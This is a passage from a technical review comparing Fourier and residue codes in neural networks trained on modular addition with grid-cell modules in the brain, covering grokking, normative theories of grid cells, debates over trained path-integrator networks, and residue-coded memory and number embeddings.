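Small changes to the starting weights don't alter the outcome, so it has a positive probability under random initialization. But in the first example, the neuron must start out active on only one of the p² pairs, which becomes less likely as p grows. A single neuron also can't solve the task, and Morwani and colleagues' theorem requires hundreds of neurons for a modulus like 113. Memana's result therefore rules out the claim that every ReLU neuron must become periodic, but it is compatible with wide networks in which some neurons die and the others do the calculation. Both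 examples also depend on the range where ReLU's output is exactly zero, so the question is still open for softplus, a smooth alternative whose output is always positive.

### Learning after the training pairs are fitted

Theories that assume training on the complete addition table do not cover grokking, in which a network first fits its training pairs and becomes accurate on other pairs only much later. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studies grokking by training on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with strong weight decay.

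At first the network memorizes its training pairs. It can answer these and their mirror images, such as 8 + 3 if it has seen 3 + 8, but it fails on the rest. Frequencies already compete within each neuron, but the losing ones persist because some pairs are missing from the training set. Next, the training loss continues to strengthen each neuron's main frequency while weight decay removes the others, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises sharply. Once the loss is close to zero, weight decay slowly removes what is left of the other frequencies.

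*Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes weight decay as a survival threshold, because a neuron lasts only if one of its frequencies grows faster than the decay. In the paper's experiments, a tenth of the training labels were random. Without weight decay, the network learned the wrong labels too and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0005, it generalized and did not fit the wrong labels, but at 0.001 training failed.

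The features can keep improving even when the training loss hardly changes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks with 512 ReLU neurons on 80% of the pairs modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, each network answered every training pair correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

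They also measured how much of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity depends only on a + b, and this share rose from about 2% to 12%. Even in the network with the largest margin it would be only 40%, because squaring also produces terms that depend on a alone, b alone or a − b. A new output layer, fitted only to the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The useful features were therefore present before the network's own output layer could use them well.

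The loss can stay flat because it also measures confidence, which can stay level after all the training answers are right. The flat loss also depended on the training method. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used updates of a fixed length, so the weights kept moving even when the gradient was small. When they changed the update rule for the hidden layers in deeper networks, the networks still generalized, but their loss kept falling. The paper's theorems start from specially constructed weights and don't show that training from ordinary random weights reaches that starting point. The result limits what researchers can infer about learning from a loss curve, and shows that much of the Fourier structure can form well after the early stage that the competition equations describe.

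### Why some networks use few frequencies

Random initialization can explain why wide networks with one hidden layer use every frequency, but not why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found the same difference between the two architectures. When their one-block transformer with modulus 113 reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs, its final state carried only 7 to 13 of the 56 frequencies. In their networks with one hidden layer, every frequency helped with unseen pairs.

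Having fewer frequencies doesn't seem to help a network use its neurons more effectively. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* compares idealized networks for addition modulo 23, each with 128 neurons of equal strength. The loss is 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and less than a trillionth with all 11. The number of frequencies a network needs depends on the learning rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks with modulus 31 needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy after standard training, and 9.3 after training with an alternative rule called DFC.

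A rough calculation suggests that weight decay may favour few frequencies in deeper networks. A frequency's effect on the output is roughly the product of its sizes in all the layers, while weight decay penalizes the squares of those sizes. With two layers of weights, two frequencies with half the effect each get the same total penalty as one with the full effect. With three layers, each of the two needs 79% of the full size in every layer, so their total penalty is 26% higher. This would fit the drop in the number of frequencies that McCracken and colleagues saw when they added an embedding or a second hidden layer. Morwani and colleagues' theorem doesn't show such a preference because its unusual measure of weight size doesn't increase when a squaring neuron's output is divided among several neurons.

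In these theories, error correction also plays no separate role in choosing frequencies. A large margin makes a network tolerate small phase errors, but training favors a large margin whether or not they occur. In the equations for early training, a frequency whose amplitude starts at zero stays at zero, so if every neuron started with the same single frequency, the network would not add others at that stage, even though they would make its answers more robust.

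## Why grid modules are optimal for tracking position

The task of a network trained on modular addition is known, and it is simplest when written in terms of waves. For grid cells, researchers know the code but have to infer the task. In the theories of range and error correction, they assumed a repeating lattice and looked for the periods that suit it best. A normative theory also has to explain the lattice itself. To test one, researchers state a goal and some constraints, search the codes that satisfy the constraints, and check whether the code that best meets the goal consists of grid modules.

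Dorrell and Whittington argue that this literature has largely converged, despite some bitter disputes. They say grid modules are the best code for an animal that has to distinguish many positions with few neurons and update its position by path integration, but that other codes do better if path integration isn't needed.

### Eight cells and fifteen positions

Suppose eight cells have to represent 15 positions along a track. If they are place cells with one field each, seven of them must each cover two neighbouring positions. If two cells are active at a time, there are 28 possible pairs, so every position can have its own pair. Each cell then has three or four fields scattered irregularly along the track. The cells could also form one grid module with a period of eight positions, or two modules with periods of three and five positions and one active cell in each.

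To compare these codes, we can scale the activity at each position so that the squares of the cells' activities add up to 1. The squared distance between the activity patterns at two positions is then 0 if the same cells are active at both, 1 if they share one of their two active cells, and 2 if they share none. The penalty in the table is the sum of exp(−d²/0.18) over all 105 pairs of positions, where d² is this squared distance. A pair adds 1 to the penalty if its positions have the same active cells, 0.004 if they share one, and almost nothing if they share none.

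| Code | Identical pairs | Pairs sharing one of two cells | Average squared distance | Penalty | Same update everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place cells | 7 | 0 | 1.87 | 7.00 | no |
| Scattered fields | 0 | 42 | 1.60 | 0.16 | no |
| One module, period 8 | 7 | 0 | 1.87 | 7.00 | yes |
| Two modules, periods 3 and 5 | 0 | 45 | 1.57 | 0.17 | yes |

Place cells have a larger average distance than scattered fields and confuse only neighbouring positions, but the penalty favours scattered fields by a wide margin. Dorrell and Whittington found the same two solutions when they optimized codes numerically with few neurons and no path integration. A loss based on average similarity produced place cells, and a loss that levels off once two positions are distinct produced cells with several irregular fields. With more neurons than positions, both losses produced place cells, even when the code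 also had to support path integration.

Grid modules are not optimal on coding quality alone. In the example, two modules encode position almost as well as the scattered code. The cells in a module are shifted copies of one another, so every cell responds identically at two positions one period apart, and the module can't distinguish them. If each cell had its own spacing or orientation, the cells could resolve one another's ambiguities.

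Models that optimize only the coding of position can still produce hexagonal firing patterns. Dorrell and Whittington discuss two such models, one by Dordek and colleagues and one by Pettersen and colleagues. In both, the lattices within a population tend to differ in orientation by 30°, which recordings do not show. Adding path integration to such models aligns the lattices' axes.

### One operation for each movement

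In the example with two modules, a step to the right activates the next cell in each module, wherever the animal is. With scattered fields, the animal would have to learn a separate change for every position. The place cells fail because a step from a field that covers two positions may lead to the next field or stay inside the same one, and the animal cannot tell which from the active cell.

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, turn this requirement into an equation:

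g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

Here g(x) lists the firing rates of all the cells at position x, and the matrix W(Δx) converts that list into the list for the new position. The matrix depends on the movement Δx but not on x, so the equation requires the code to have translation symmetry.

Since shifting a wave does not change its frequency, sums of waves satisfy the equation. Dorrell and colleagues treat the space as part of a very large torus, where these are the only solutions:

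g(x) = a₀ + Σ [a_d sin(k_d · x) + b_d cos(k_d · x)]

Each k_d is a frequency with a direction, and a₀, a_d and b_d contain one number per cell. Each frequency takes up two dimensions, one for its sine and one for its cosine, so N cells can represent fewer than N/2 frequencies, or at most 49 for a hundred cells.

This limit rules out most codes when cells are scarce, because every cell has to build its firing pattern from the same few waves. A single narrow field in a large space contains a wide spread of frequencies, as does an irregular set of fields. Place cells remain possible when there are enough cells to represent all of these frequencies.

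The argument assumes that grid cells are for path integration, which is itself an inference. Dorrell and Whittington's most precise evidence comes from Gil and colleagues (2018), who removed NMDA glutamate receptors from an area of the mouse brain that includes the entorhinal cortex. Grid firing deteriorated while other spatial cells kept working, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington originally called the behavioural evidence "specific and strong". Reviewers for the journal eLife objected that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that the results could be interpreted in other ways. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate the claim, though they still think the experiments and models together support path integration.

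### Firing rates cannot be negative

Waves have negative values, which firing rates can't represent directly. A cell can add constant background activity to keep the total from going below zero, but this background carries no information about position and uses up part of the cell's limited activity.

Suppose a cell fires at the rate 1 + cos x. Only a third of its energy (its average squared rate) is in the part that varies with position. A firing rate can't be negative, so the wave's troughs limit how large that part can be. Adding a wave with twice the frequency can raise the troughs. For example, the rate 1 + 4/3 cos x + 2/3 cos 2x never falls below zero, and 53% of its energy is in the varying part. Adding a wave with an unrelated frequency lowers the share, because its troughs eventually coincide with those of the first wave. With two unrelated waves of equal size, the share is at most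 20%.

Each cell should therefore combine frequencies that are multiples of a common base, which makes its firing pattern a repeating lattice. The population can use only a few frequencies, so the other cells have to reuse them. They can do this by shifting the same pattern, which produces a module. Dorrell and colleagues support this step with an informal argument and simulations, not a proof.

The argument so far applies to any lattice. The hexagonal lattice follows from which positions the animal needs to tell apart. Waves much longer than the area it visits barely change within that area, and very short waves separate places the animal doesn't need to distinguish. The useful frequencies therefore lie in a ring around zero. A hexagonal arrangement fits the most frequencies into this ring, and it produces hexagonal firing patterns.

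### One module or several

Dorrell and colleagues first analysed a loss that rewards only the average squared distance between codes. For a sum of waves, this average depends on their total energy and not on their frequencies. The average gap between right and wrong answers in modular addition was also independent of the frequencies. A second module with an unrelated spacing therefore adds nothing to the average, and it takes up frequencies that could have sharpened the first module's fields, so one module is best under this loss. In the table, a single module has the larger average distance, 1.87 compared with 1.57, although it makes seven pairs of positions indistinguishable.

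Dorrell and Whittington call such losses "functionally linear" because they correspond to reading position from the code with weighted sums. When each cell fires at many positions, reading position requires detecting that particular cells are active together, which a weighted sum can't do. Linear losses therefore don't reward information in combinations of cells.

The alternative that Dorrell and colleagues propose is the average, over pairs of positions that the animal visits, of

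χ(x, x′) × exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

The factor χ is close to 0 for neighbouring positions and close to 1 for distant ones. Once two codes are much more than σ apart, separating them further hardly lowers the loss, so the remaining gains come from separating positions whose codes are still similar. In the table, where σ is 0.3 and all pairs count equally, replacing one module with two cuts the penalty from 7.00 to 0.17.

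As with the residue range, a second module helps most if its frequencies are not in a simple ratio to the first module's. But each cell needs harmonically related frequencies to keep its firing rate above zero. Dorrell and colleagues call this conflict a "harmonic tussle". Separate modules resolve it because frequencies can be related within each module but unrelated between modules. In their simulations, the best code had three modules with roughly hexagonal patterns.

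One of the eLife reviewers asked whether the existence of several modules might need a different explanation. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they know of no competing theory of the modules' purpose. But modules may not need a purpose, since in Khona and colleagues' model of development they form from gradual changes across the cortex, without optimization for any code.

### Predictions about real grid cells

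The theory predicts how modules should be oriented relative to each other. Two lattices overlap most when their axes are parallel or 30° apart. Dorrell and colleagues calculate that the best offset is about 4°, or between 3° and 8° depending on the width of the fields. Many of the modules that Stensola and colleagues recorded differ in orientation by similarly small angles.

It also suggests why only some modules rescaled when Stensola and colleagues shortened a box from 150 to 100 cm. According to Dorrell and colleagues, the best waves fit a whole number of times between the walls. A wave that fits three times into 150 cm also fits twice into 100 cm, so it can stay the same, while most others have to change.

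A third prediction is that the number of neurons in a module grows with the square of the ratio of spacing to field width, since sharper fields need more frequencies. In Stensola and colleagues' data, the most sharply peaked grids were indeed recorded most often. But this comparison assumes that the electrodes sampled all modules evenly, and Dorrell and colleagues call their analysis rudimentary.

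Other findings fit the theory less well. The theory favours non-harmonic spacing ratios, but the rat with four clear modules had nearly harmonic ones. The theory also predicts regular lattices in three dimensions, which recordings have not found. Dorrell and colleagues suggested that navigation in three dimensions might be suboptimal, which defends the theory but does not explain why its prediction failed. In their reply to the reviewers, Dorrell and Whittington cite newer work by Qi and Yartsev (2026) that relates three-dimensional firing to a sequence of two-dimensional projections.

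Cells within a module also vary slightly in spacing and orientation, as Redman reported. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that a theory allowing small errors in path integration might reproduce this variation.

### Do grid cells emerge from training?

Training a neural network is another way to search for the best code. In a typical experiment, researchers train a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one moment to the next, to compute an animal's position from its velocity. They then look for grid cells among the network's internal units.

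*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported units with grid-like and band-like patterns in networks trained to output x and y coordinates. Dorrell and Whittington note that many of the grids were square. That year, Banino and colleagues also found somewhat grid-like units in a larger navigation model with heavy dropout. Sorscher and colleagues later argued that these patterns were no more regular than filtered random noise.

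Sorscher and colleagues obtained clear hexagonal grids by changing the training targets from coordinates to the activity of artificial place cells. Each cell's activity had a central bump of excitation surrounded by inhibition. A plain Gaussian bump consists mostly of long waves. Subtracting a wider bump removes the longest ones and leaves a peak at an intermediate frequency. According to their theory, a network trained on these targets learns mainly waves near that frequency, and requiring its activity to be non-negative makes the waves combine into a hexagonal pattern. They presented the result as evidence that grid cells arise generically in networks that learn path integration.

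Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). (Fiete also led the 2008 analysis of grid cells as a residue code.) They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated box 2.2 m wide and counted a network as successful at path integration if its position error was below 10 cm. Most networks succeeded, but few had even one unit that passed a lenient test for grid cells. Networks trained to output coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps did not develop grids.

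Grids appeared mainly when the target was a difference of softmaxes, in which each bump is scaled across all the output cells before the subtraction. Schaeffer and colleagues found this version in the published code, although the papers described an ordinary difference of Gaussians, which produced no grids when they tried it. Even with the softmax version, whether grids formed depended on the settings and on chance differences between training runs. The width of the targets set the grid spacing, and almost every network had just one module. With more realistic targets, which varied in size and had several fields, the networks tracked position equally well but no longer formed grids.

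Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues dispute that reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). In their summary, Sorscher and colleagues said that their theory already predicted which targets would fail, that Gaussian targets could produce grids with suitable settings, and that grids were robust to changes in target width.

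The critics answered each point with further experiments:

- The theory gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. Outside the predicted range of targets no lattices formed, but inside it most networks failed too.
- The new code for Gaussian targets produced square lattices, not hexagonal ones. It used a more complex network with 50% dropout, and the lattices disappeared when the critics reduced the dropout.
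- The evidence for robustness covered target widths from 11 to 13 cm. Between 8 and 20 cm, grids came and went, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

They also found that non-negative activity produced square as well as hexagonal lattices in the same networks.

These experiments contradict the claim that path integration alone leads to grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington point out that the theory could still be right about the brain, because the brain might happen to use the required settings. They consider the targets a more serious problem, since recorded place cells do not show the inhibitory surround. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* likewise compares two of the theory's assumptions with place cell recordings and finds that neither is likely to be true.

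Path integration still matters in these models because it gives the hexagonal patterns common axes, which a module requires. The targets can produce hexagonal patterns in networks that receive no velocity input, but the orientations of those patterns don't match.

Another argument for the trained networks is that they predict neural recordings well. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) reported that such networks explained the activity of mouse entorhinal cells almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the close match partly reflects how many independent activity patterns a network provides for the statistical fit. Networks with more varied activity scored higher, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

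Claims of spontaneous grids continued in November 2025 with *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, which describes hexagonal patterns forming in a recurrent network trained to predict its own future sensory state. Such claims need tests with alternative prediction targets to show whether the patterns come from the task or from the choice of target.

### Several modules without position targets

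Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, removed the position targets altogether. They generated a random sequence of velocities and shuffled its order many times. The resulting paths all start and end at the same places and often cross in between. The network received only the velocities, and training combined four losses:

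- **Path invariance** makes the code the same whenever two paths reach the same place.
- **Separation** pushes apart the codes of distant places, levelling off as in Dorrell and colleagues' loss.
- **Capacity** keeps all the codes within a small part of the available space, which leaves room for places outside the training area.
- **Conformal isometry** makes steps of equal length change the code by equal amounts in every direction.

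The network learned three modules. Its training paths stayed within 1.2 m of the start, but the grids kept the same spacing in boxes up to 4 m wide. Several modules appeared across a range of settings, though limited computing power prevented a broader search.

Schaeffer and colleagues' results are the best evidence from a trained network that the requirements in Dorrell and Whittington's account are sufficient. They aren't evidence that grid cells emerge from a generic task, because Schaeffer and colleagues derived the losses from known strengths of the grid code and built in the rule that each velocity has its own matrix W. The results also complicate the explanation of why there are several modules, because only one formed when the capacity loss was removed, even though the separation loss still levelled off. A nonlinear loss may therefore be necessary for several modules, but it was not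 enough in this network.

Some other models have several modules because their designers built them in. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) reports hexagonal patterns in a network with 150 modules, whose spacings form three clusters. Dorrell and Whittington classify this family of models as modular from the start. But without the loss that preserves distances, the patterns looked like stripes.

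### Band cells and conjunctive cells

Even when a trained network has the right firing patterns, it may integrate movement differently from the brain. The entorhinal cortex contains conjunctive cells, which fire in a grid pattern but only when the animal is heading in a particular direction. In the leading mechanistic models, a grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice. Each conjunctive cell excites grid cells whose lattice is shifted in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. When the animal heads north, the north-preferring cells are the most active and shift the module's activity north. Mosheiff and Burak's model uses the same principle in one dimension. Vollan and colleagues estimated the connections between the two cell types from the timing of their spikes and found this shifted arrangement.

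Schøyen et al. and Pettersen et al. found that standard recurrent networks, which receive velocity as an ordinary input, develop band-like cells that fire along parallel stripes. The band cells appear to do the path integration, because the networks can still track position without their grid cells.

Chu and colleagues (2025) explain that the network splits movement across a surface into movement along two directions. For each direction, a ring of cells tracks a phase, and these cells fire in stripes because they ignore movement along the stripes. The two phases together specify a position within the lattice. The network then builds grid cells from the stripes because its training loss rewards grid-like patterns.

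Models with a separate matrix for each movement don't settle the question, because velocity changes their connections instead of acting through particular cells. A brain can't rewire itself at every step, but Dorrell and Whittington suggest that it could get the same effect by using movement signals to gate its neurons, which might also account for conjunctive cells. No normative model has yet produced hexagonal lattices, shared axes, several modules and conjunctive cells together.

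The two mechanisms imply different effects of damage to grid cells. In the standard networks, path integration survives the loss of the grid cells. In Gil and colleagues' experiment, mice got worse at path integration when their grid firing deteriorated. This favours a mechanism that uses the grid cells, although the treatment may also have affected other parts of the circuit.

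## Networks built to use residue codes

Researchers who build a residue code into a network choose the periods themselves, so they can measure how the choice affects range and robustness. Some of these networks work well because their periods are coprime, while others would work just as well with any set of different periods.

### Residue vectors

Kymn and colleagues start with one random vector per modulus. For modulus 7, each of the vector's D components is a complex number of length 1 whose phase is a random multiple of a seventh of a turn. Raising every component to the power of 40 multiplies its phase by 40 and gives the vector for 40. The number 5 has the same vector, because 40 and 5 have the same residue modulo 7.

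Each component is therefore a circle with a random frequency. All the frequencies occur about equally often, so the vectors for different residues are nearly unrelated, and neighbouring residues are no more alike than distant ones. In addition modulo 13, using every frequency likewise gave all the wrong answers the same score.

Kymn and colleagues combine a number's residues into a single vector by multiplying the vectors for the different moduli component by component. For moduli 3, 5 and 7, the product has D components and repeats only after 105. Multiplying the vectors for two numbers in the same way adds the numbers, so the vectors for 40 and 23 give the vector for 63. A second component-wise operation multiplies the numbers, provided the moduli are prime.

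A resonator network can read a number from its vector using only 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 stored vectors, instead of comparing the vector with all 105 possibilities. It keeps a guess for each residue and updates the guesses in turn until they stop changing. To update the guess for modulus 7, it divides the combined vector by its current guesses for 3 and 5. If those are right, the result is exactly the vector for the residue modulo 7. The network compares the result with the seven stored vectors, adds these up in proportion to their similarity, and resets every component to length 1.

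Decoding fails when the range is too large for the number of components, D. With two moduli, the largest range that the network decoded with at least 95% accuracy grew roughly as the square of D. The fitted curve gives a maximum of about 160,000 for 1,024 components, and with 4,096 components the maximum exceeded two million.

In *Binding in hippocampal-entorhinal circuits enables compositionality in cognitive maps*, Kymn, Mazelet and colleagues (2024) measured how the range M grows with D for different numbers of moduli. They also predicted this growth by counting connections. Storing a code with range M takes about M log M bits, and a network with K moduli of similar size has about D × M^(1/K) connections. If each connection stores a fixed amount of information, M grows roughly as D^(K/(K − 1)).

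| Number of moduli | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent | Effect of doubling D on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.05 | 4.1 times |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 2.3 times |

The range of the code grows exponentially with the number of moduli, but for a fixed D, adding moduli reduces the range that this decoder can handle. Fiete and colleagues' estimate for grid cells left out decoding, so it doesn't include any such limit. Adding moduli does save memory, since a range of about a million takes about 2,000 stored vectors with two moduli and about 130 with four.

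The long range depends on coprime moduli. The moduli 4, 5 and 6 also need 15 stored vectors, but their code repeats after 60 numbers instead of 105.

The network tolerates noise because it averages over many components, 1,024 in the main noise tests. Every combination of residues stands for a valid number in this code, so there are no spare residues to reveal an error. In the 2024 experiments, random phase errors of about 20° left the information in a vector almost unchanged, but more noise shortened the usable range. Noise in the stored vectors did the most harm, followed by noise at each update and then noise in the input.

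### Grid modules coupled to place cells

The 2024 model applies the same scheme to the hippocampus. Each grid module holds the vector for one residue, and the place cells hold the combined vector. At each step, each module first corrects its vector using the place cells and the other modules. A movement signal then multiplies each module's vector, which shifts its phase. Finally, the product of the modules' vectors becomes the place cells' new vector.

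Kymn and colleagues tested the model on simulated rat paths. When the place vector was noisy, the correction kept the estimated position accurate for much longer. Errors that shifted all the modules together, such as those in the movement signal, still built up, as in Sreenivasan and Fiete's network. Visual cues linked to particular places reduced this drift.

The model can also represent positions between whole numbers. Even with phase errors of about 30°, the network could locate a position to within 0.07 of the spacing between whole numbers. Another vector can identify the room, so the same grid modules can serve several environments.

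For movement on a surface, Kymn and colleagues use three axes at 120° to one another and choose the phases so that equal steps along all three cancel. This gives each module a hexagonal pattern. They count 3m² − 3m + 1 distinct states for modulus m, compared with m² on a square lattice. For m = 5, that is 61 states compared with 25. But their count includes duplicates. Because equal steps cancel and each axis repeats after five steps, one step along each of two axes gives the same vector as four steps along the third. Removing the duplicates leaves 25 states, the same number as the square lattice, so any advantage of the hexagonal pattern must come from how it arranges the states.

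The model assumes that the moduli are coprime. It shows what such modules could do together, but not that a rat's modules have suitable spacings. It also requires neurons that multiply their inputs. Kymn and colleagues suggest this could happen in dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals.

### Stability from many firing fields

A network that keeps a position in memory has to resist drift. In the usual model, a bump of activity can rest anywhere along a line of cells, so noise gradually moves it. Giving the bump a limited number of resting places stops the drift but lowers the resolution. If the resting places are too close together, noise pushes the bump from one to the next.

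Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues argue in *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes* (2025) that cells with many firing fields avoid this trade-off. Suppose 4,096 cells cover one metre. If each cell has a single field, it switches on once and off once, so moving along the whole metre causes at most 8,192 switches, or about 8 per millimetre. Eight fields per cell raise this to about 66 per millimetre. The activity patterns for two positions a millimetre apart then differ in many more cells, so noise is less likely to turn one pattern into the other.

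Cotteret and colleagues simulated a network whose cells form blocks that resemble grid modules. The cells in a block share one frequency, and exactly one of them is active at any position. They added random errors as large as the connection strengths, and at every step they set 10% of the cells at random. A network of 4,096 cells still stored a position on a one-metre line to about a millimetre. Raising the frequencies reduced drift in the stored position, but slightly less than proportionally, because storing more distinct states causes more interference.

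The gain comes from the number of fields and doesn't depend on coprime periods. Cotteret and colleagues drew the frequencies at random, and the blocks only have to avoid realigning within the metre. The argument also doesn't justify the word "requires" in the title, because a cell with eight irregularly scattered fields switches as often as one with eight regular fields. The number of switches therefore can't explain why grid cells fire periodically.

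### Copying up to the product of the periods

Transformers usually copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the last few characters and writing the character that followed it. This fails on long runs of the same letter because every position looks the same. When asked to copy 300 b's, the language model Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small transformer a residue code for position. Markers stand at the start of the original text and at the start of the copy. In the first layer, four attention heads can attend to the nearest preceding marker, and each rotates its output vector by an angle proportional to the distance from that marker. The rotations have periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, so the heads can give every position four residues. To find the next character, the second layer can attend to the position in the original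 whose residues are all one step ahead of the current position's. Guo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy any string this way, up to a chosen length, with very low numerical precision.

The network had fixed rotations and had to learn to use them. It trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters and copied test strings in that range perfectly. On strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, it copied 98.0% of random strings and 99.8% of strings made of one repeated letter without error. For each prediction, the network received the correct copy up to that point. Accuracy on random strings dropped sharply just beyond 5,005 letters. That length is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13, so two positions 5,005 apart have the same four residues. Strings of one repeated letter are less affected, because a network that reads from the wrong position usually still finds the right letter.

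The range here comes from the coprime periods, since it is 385 times the longest period. But a code that uses its full range has no redundancy. For example, two positions 1,925 apart fall at the same points on the circles for periods 5, 7 and 11, and are only one step apart on the circle for 13. If the second layer adds up the cosines with equal weights, the correct position scores 4 and the position 1,925 away scores 3.89.

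Coprime periods alone were not enough either. In a control experiment, Guo and colleagues applied the same rotations to the vectors that attention compares to compute its weights, instead of the vectors that it returns. The network then made at least one error in every string of 2,000 letters. On strings of one repeated letter, it copied every character correctly but never stopped at the end. Because the source letters are identical, shifting attention among them doesn't change what the layer returns.

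Rotating the compared vectors can work on other tasks. This method, called RoPE, is common in language models. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) reports tests on string patterns that involve counting modulo some number. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols generalized perfectly to much longer ones when the rotations had periods chosen for the task, but not when they had conventional periods. This benefit seems to come from matching the period to the task, whether or not the periods are coprime.

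### A controller that can't see its clocks

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, November 2026) describes a machine that keeps its position code separate from the rule it learns. A controller, a recurrent network with 256 units, reads one symbol at a time. The machine's memory has three clocks, each made of cycles with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 states that advance together, so each clock has 2,310 different readings. At each step, the controller can move a clock by up to two places in either direction or reset it to zero. The memory then stores a record of that moment under the current readings.

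The controller has no access to the clock readings. The memory takes a clock's current reading, sometimes shifted by a small fixed offset, and searches for the latest record made when that clock, or another one, showed the resulting value. The controller receives that record or a signal that there is none.

To reverse a string, the controller moves a clock forward by one for each symbol it reads and back by one for each symbol it writes. Each search finds the symbol stored at the clock's current position. The controller follows the same steps for every symbol, so a rule learned on short strings can also work on long ones.

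He and Wu's range theorem gives a condition under which the clocks are large enough. Let L be the product of the cycle lengths. The span of an input is the largest distance, on a clock that never wraps round, between a reading the machine searches for and the reading of any record it might find. If the span is less than L, the machine behaves exactly as it would with a clock that never wraps round. Otherwise, the first mistake must be a search that finds a record whose reading is a whole multiple of L away from the one sought.

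With cycles of 2 and 3, for example, L is 6. If the machine reverses ABCDEFGH, it writes HGFEDC correctly. It then looks for B, but H has the same reading and is more recent, so it writes H. In place of A, it writes G. For a string of n random bits with n greater than L, the first L answers are right and half of the others are right by chance. The expected accuracy is therefore

(L + ½(n − L))/n

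With L = 60, this gives 80% for 100 bits and 56% for 500.

He and Wu trained the machine on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested it on lengths up to 500. It solved nine tasks, including reversal, duplication and binary addition, which none of their LSTMs or transformers solved. They then replaced the cycles without retraining the controller. Beyond the range, accuracy on reversal differed from the formula's prediction by 0.27 percentage points on average. Controllers trained to reverse strings of at most five symbols could reverse strings of a million symbols without error once they had cycles of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, whose product is 1,062,347.

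He and Wu designed the machine's memory, including the clocks, the filing and the search, and training shaped only the controller. The agreement with the theorem therefore largely follows from the design. The new finding is that the controller can learn how to move the clocks when trained on inputs and outputs alone. The comparison with LSTMs and transformers shows the value of a suitable memory, since other networks with a built-in stack or tape also generalize on such tasks.

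The coprime cycles use only 83 states in total to provide the same range as a single cycle with 1,062,347 states, although the memory still has to store a million records. They aren't the reason the rule works on longer inputs, because the single cycle would behave identically.

The learned rule generalizes because it doesn't depend on the clock readings. When He and Wu replaced exact matches with graded ones that also counted nearby readings, accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48% and 71% on the tasks that need memory. However, hiding the readings isn't always necessary. When He and Wu gave controllers the clock phases, those trained on reversal, duplication or stack manipulation learned to ignore the phases and still made no errors at length 500.

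They also built the clocks from simulated neurons, with place cells that detect when a combination of phases returns. A place cell that needs all five phases to match fires again after 2,310 steps. If it allows one mismatch, it fires again after 210 steps, and if it allows two, after 30.

### Periods that are powers of ten

The Fourier number embedding (FoNE) of Zhou and colleagues encodes each number for a language model as positions on circles with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The model receives 567 as a single token, with phases of 7/10, 67/100 and 567/1,000 of a turn. The code is nested, so its range equals its longest period.

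The code lets a transformer learn addition from far fewer examples. On numbers with six digits, three of them after the decimal point, it reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples, compared with 409,600 when it used ordinary tokens. In the version published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues report that a model with 38 million parameters did better at arithmetic than a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion.

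These gains don't come from coprime periods. Adding circles based on 2 and 5, like those in Llama, made no difference to accuracy, which was already at or near 100%. When Zhou and colleagues used only circles based on 5, accuracy on addition fell to about 1.5%. Such circles can't distinguish a 2 from a 7, and guessing between two options for each of six digits would give 1.6%. The experiment shows that the circles have to distinguish all ten digits, but it doesn't test whether circles based on 2 and 5 would be enough together, as the Chinese remainder theorem implies.

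In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested the embedding on harder problems, with up to 15 significant digits. Small models learned addition with it but struggled with multiplication and division, and an encoding based on binary digits did better. Zhou and colleagues had reported nearly perfect multiplication, but only for much smaller numbers.

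Kreitner and colleagues attribute the difficulty of multiplication to the limited precision of each phase. Unlike addition, multiplication needs more detail than any one circle provides, so the network has to combine the circles to recover the digits, multiply, and convert the result back into phases.

Small coprime moduli would avoid this problem for whole numbers. Modulo 7, the numbers 40 and 2 have residues 5 and 2. Multiplying these residues gives 10, which has residue 3, as does 80, the product of 40 and 2. The circle for 7 has to distinguish only seven phases, and the calculation doesn't use the other circles. Kymn and colleagues' residue vectors multiply in this way, but Kreitner and colleagues did not test such a code. The method also doesn't extend to fractions, which their problems include.

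## Whether the two codes are the same solution, and how to test it

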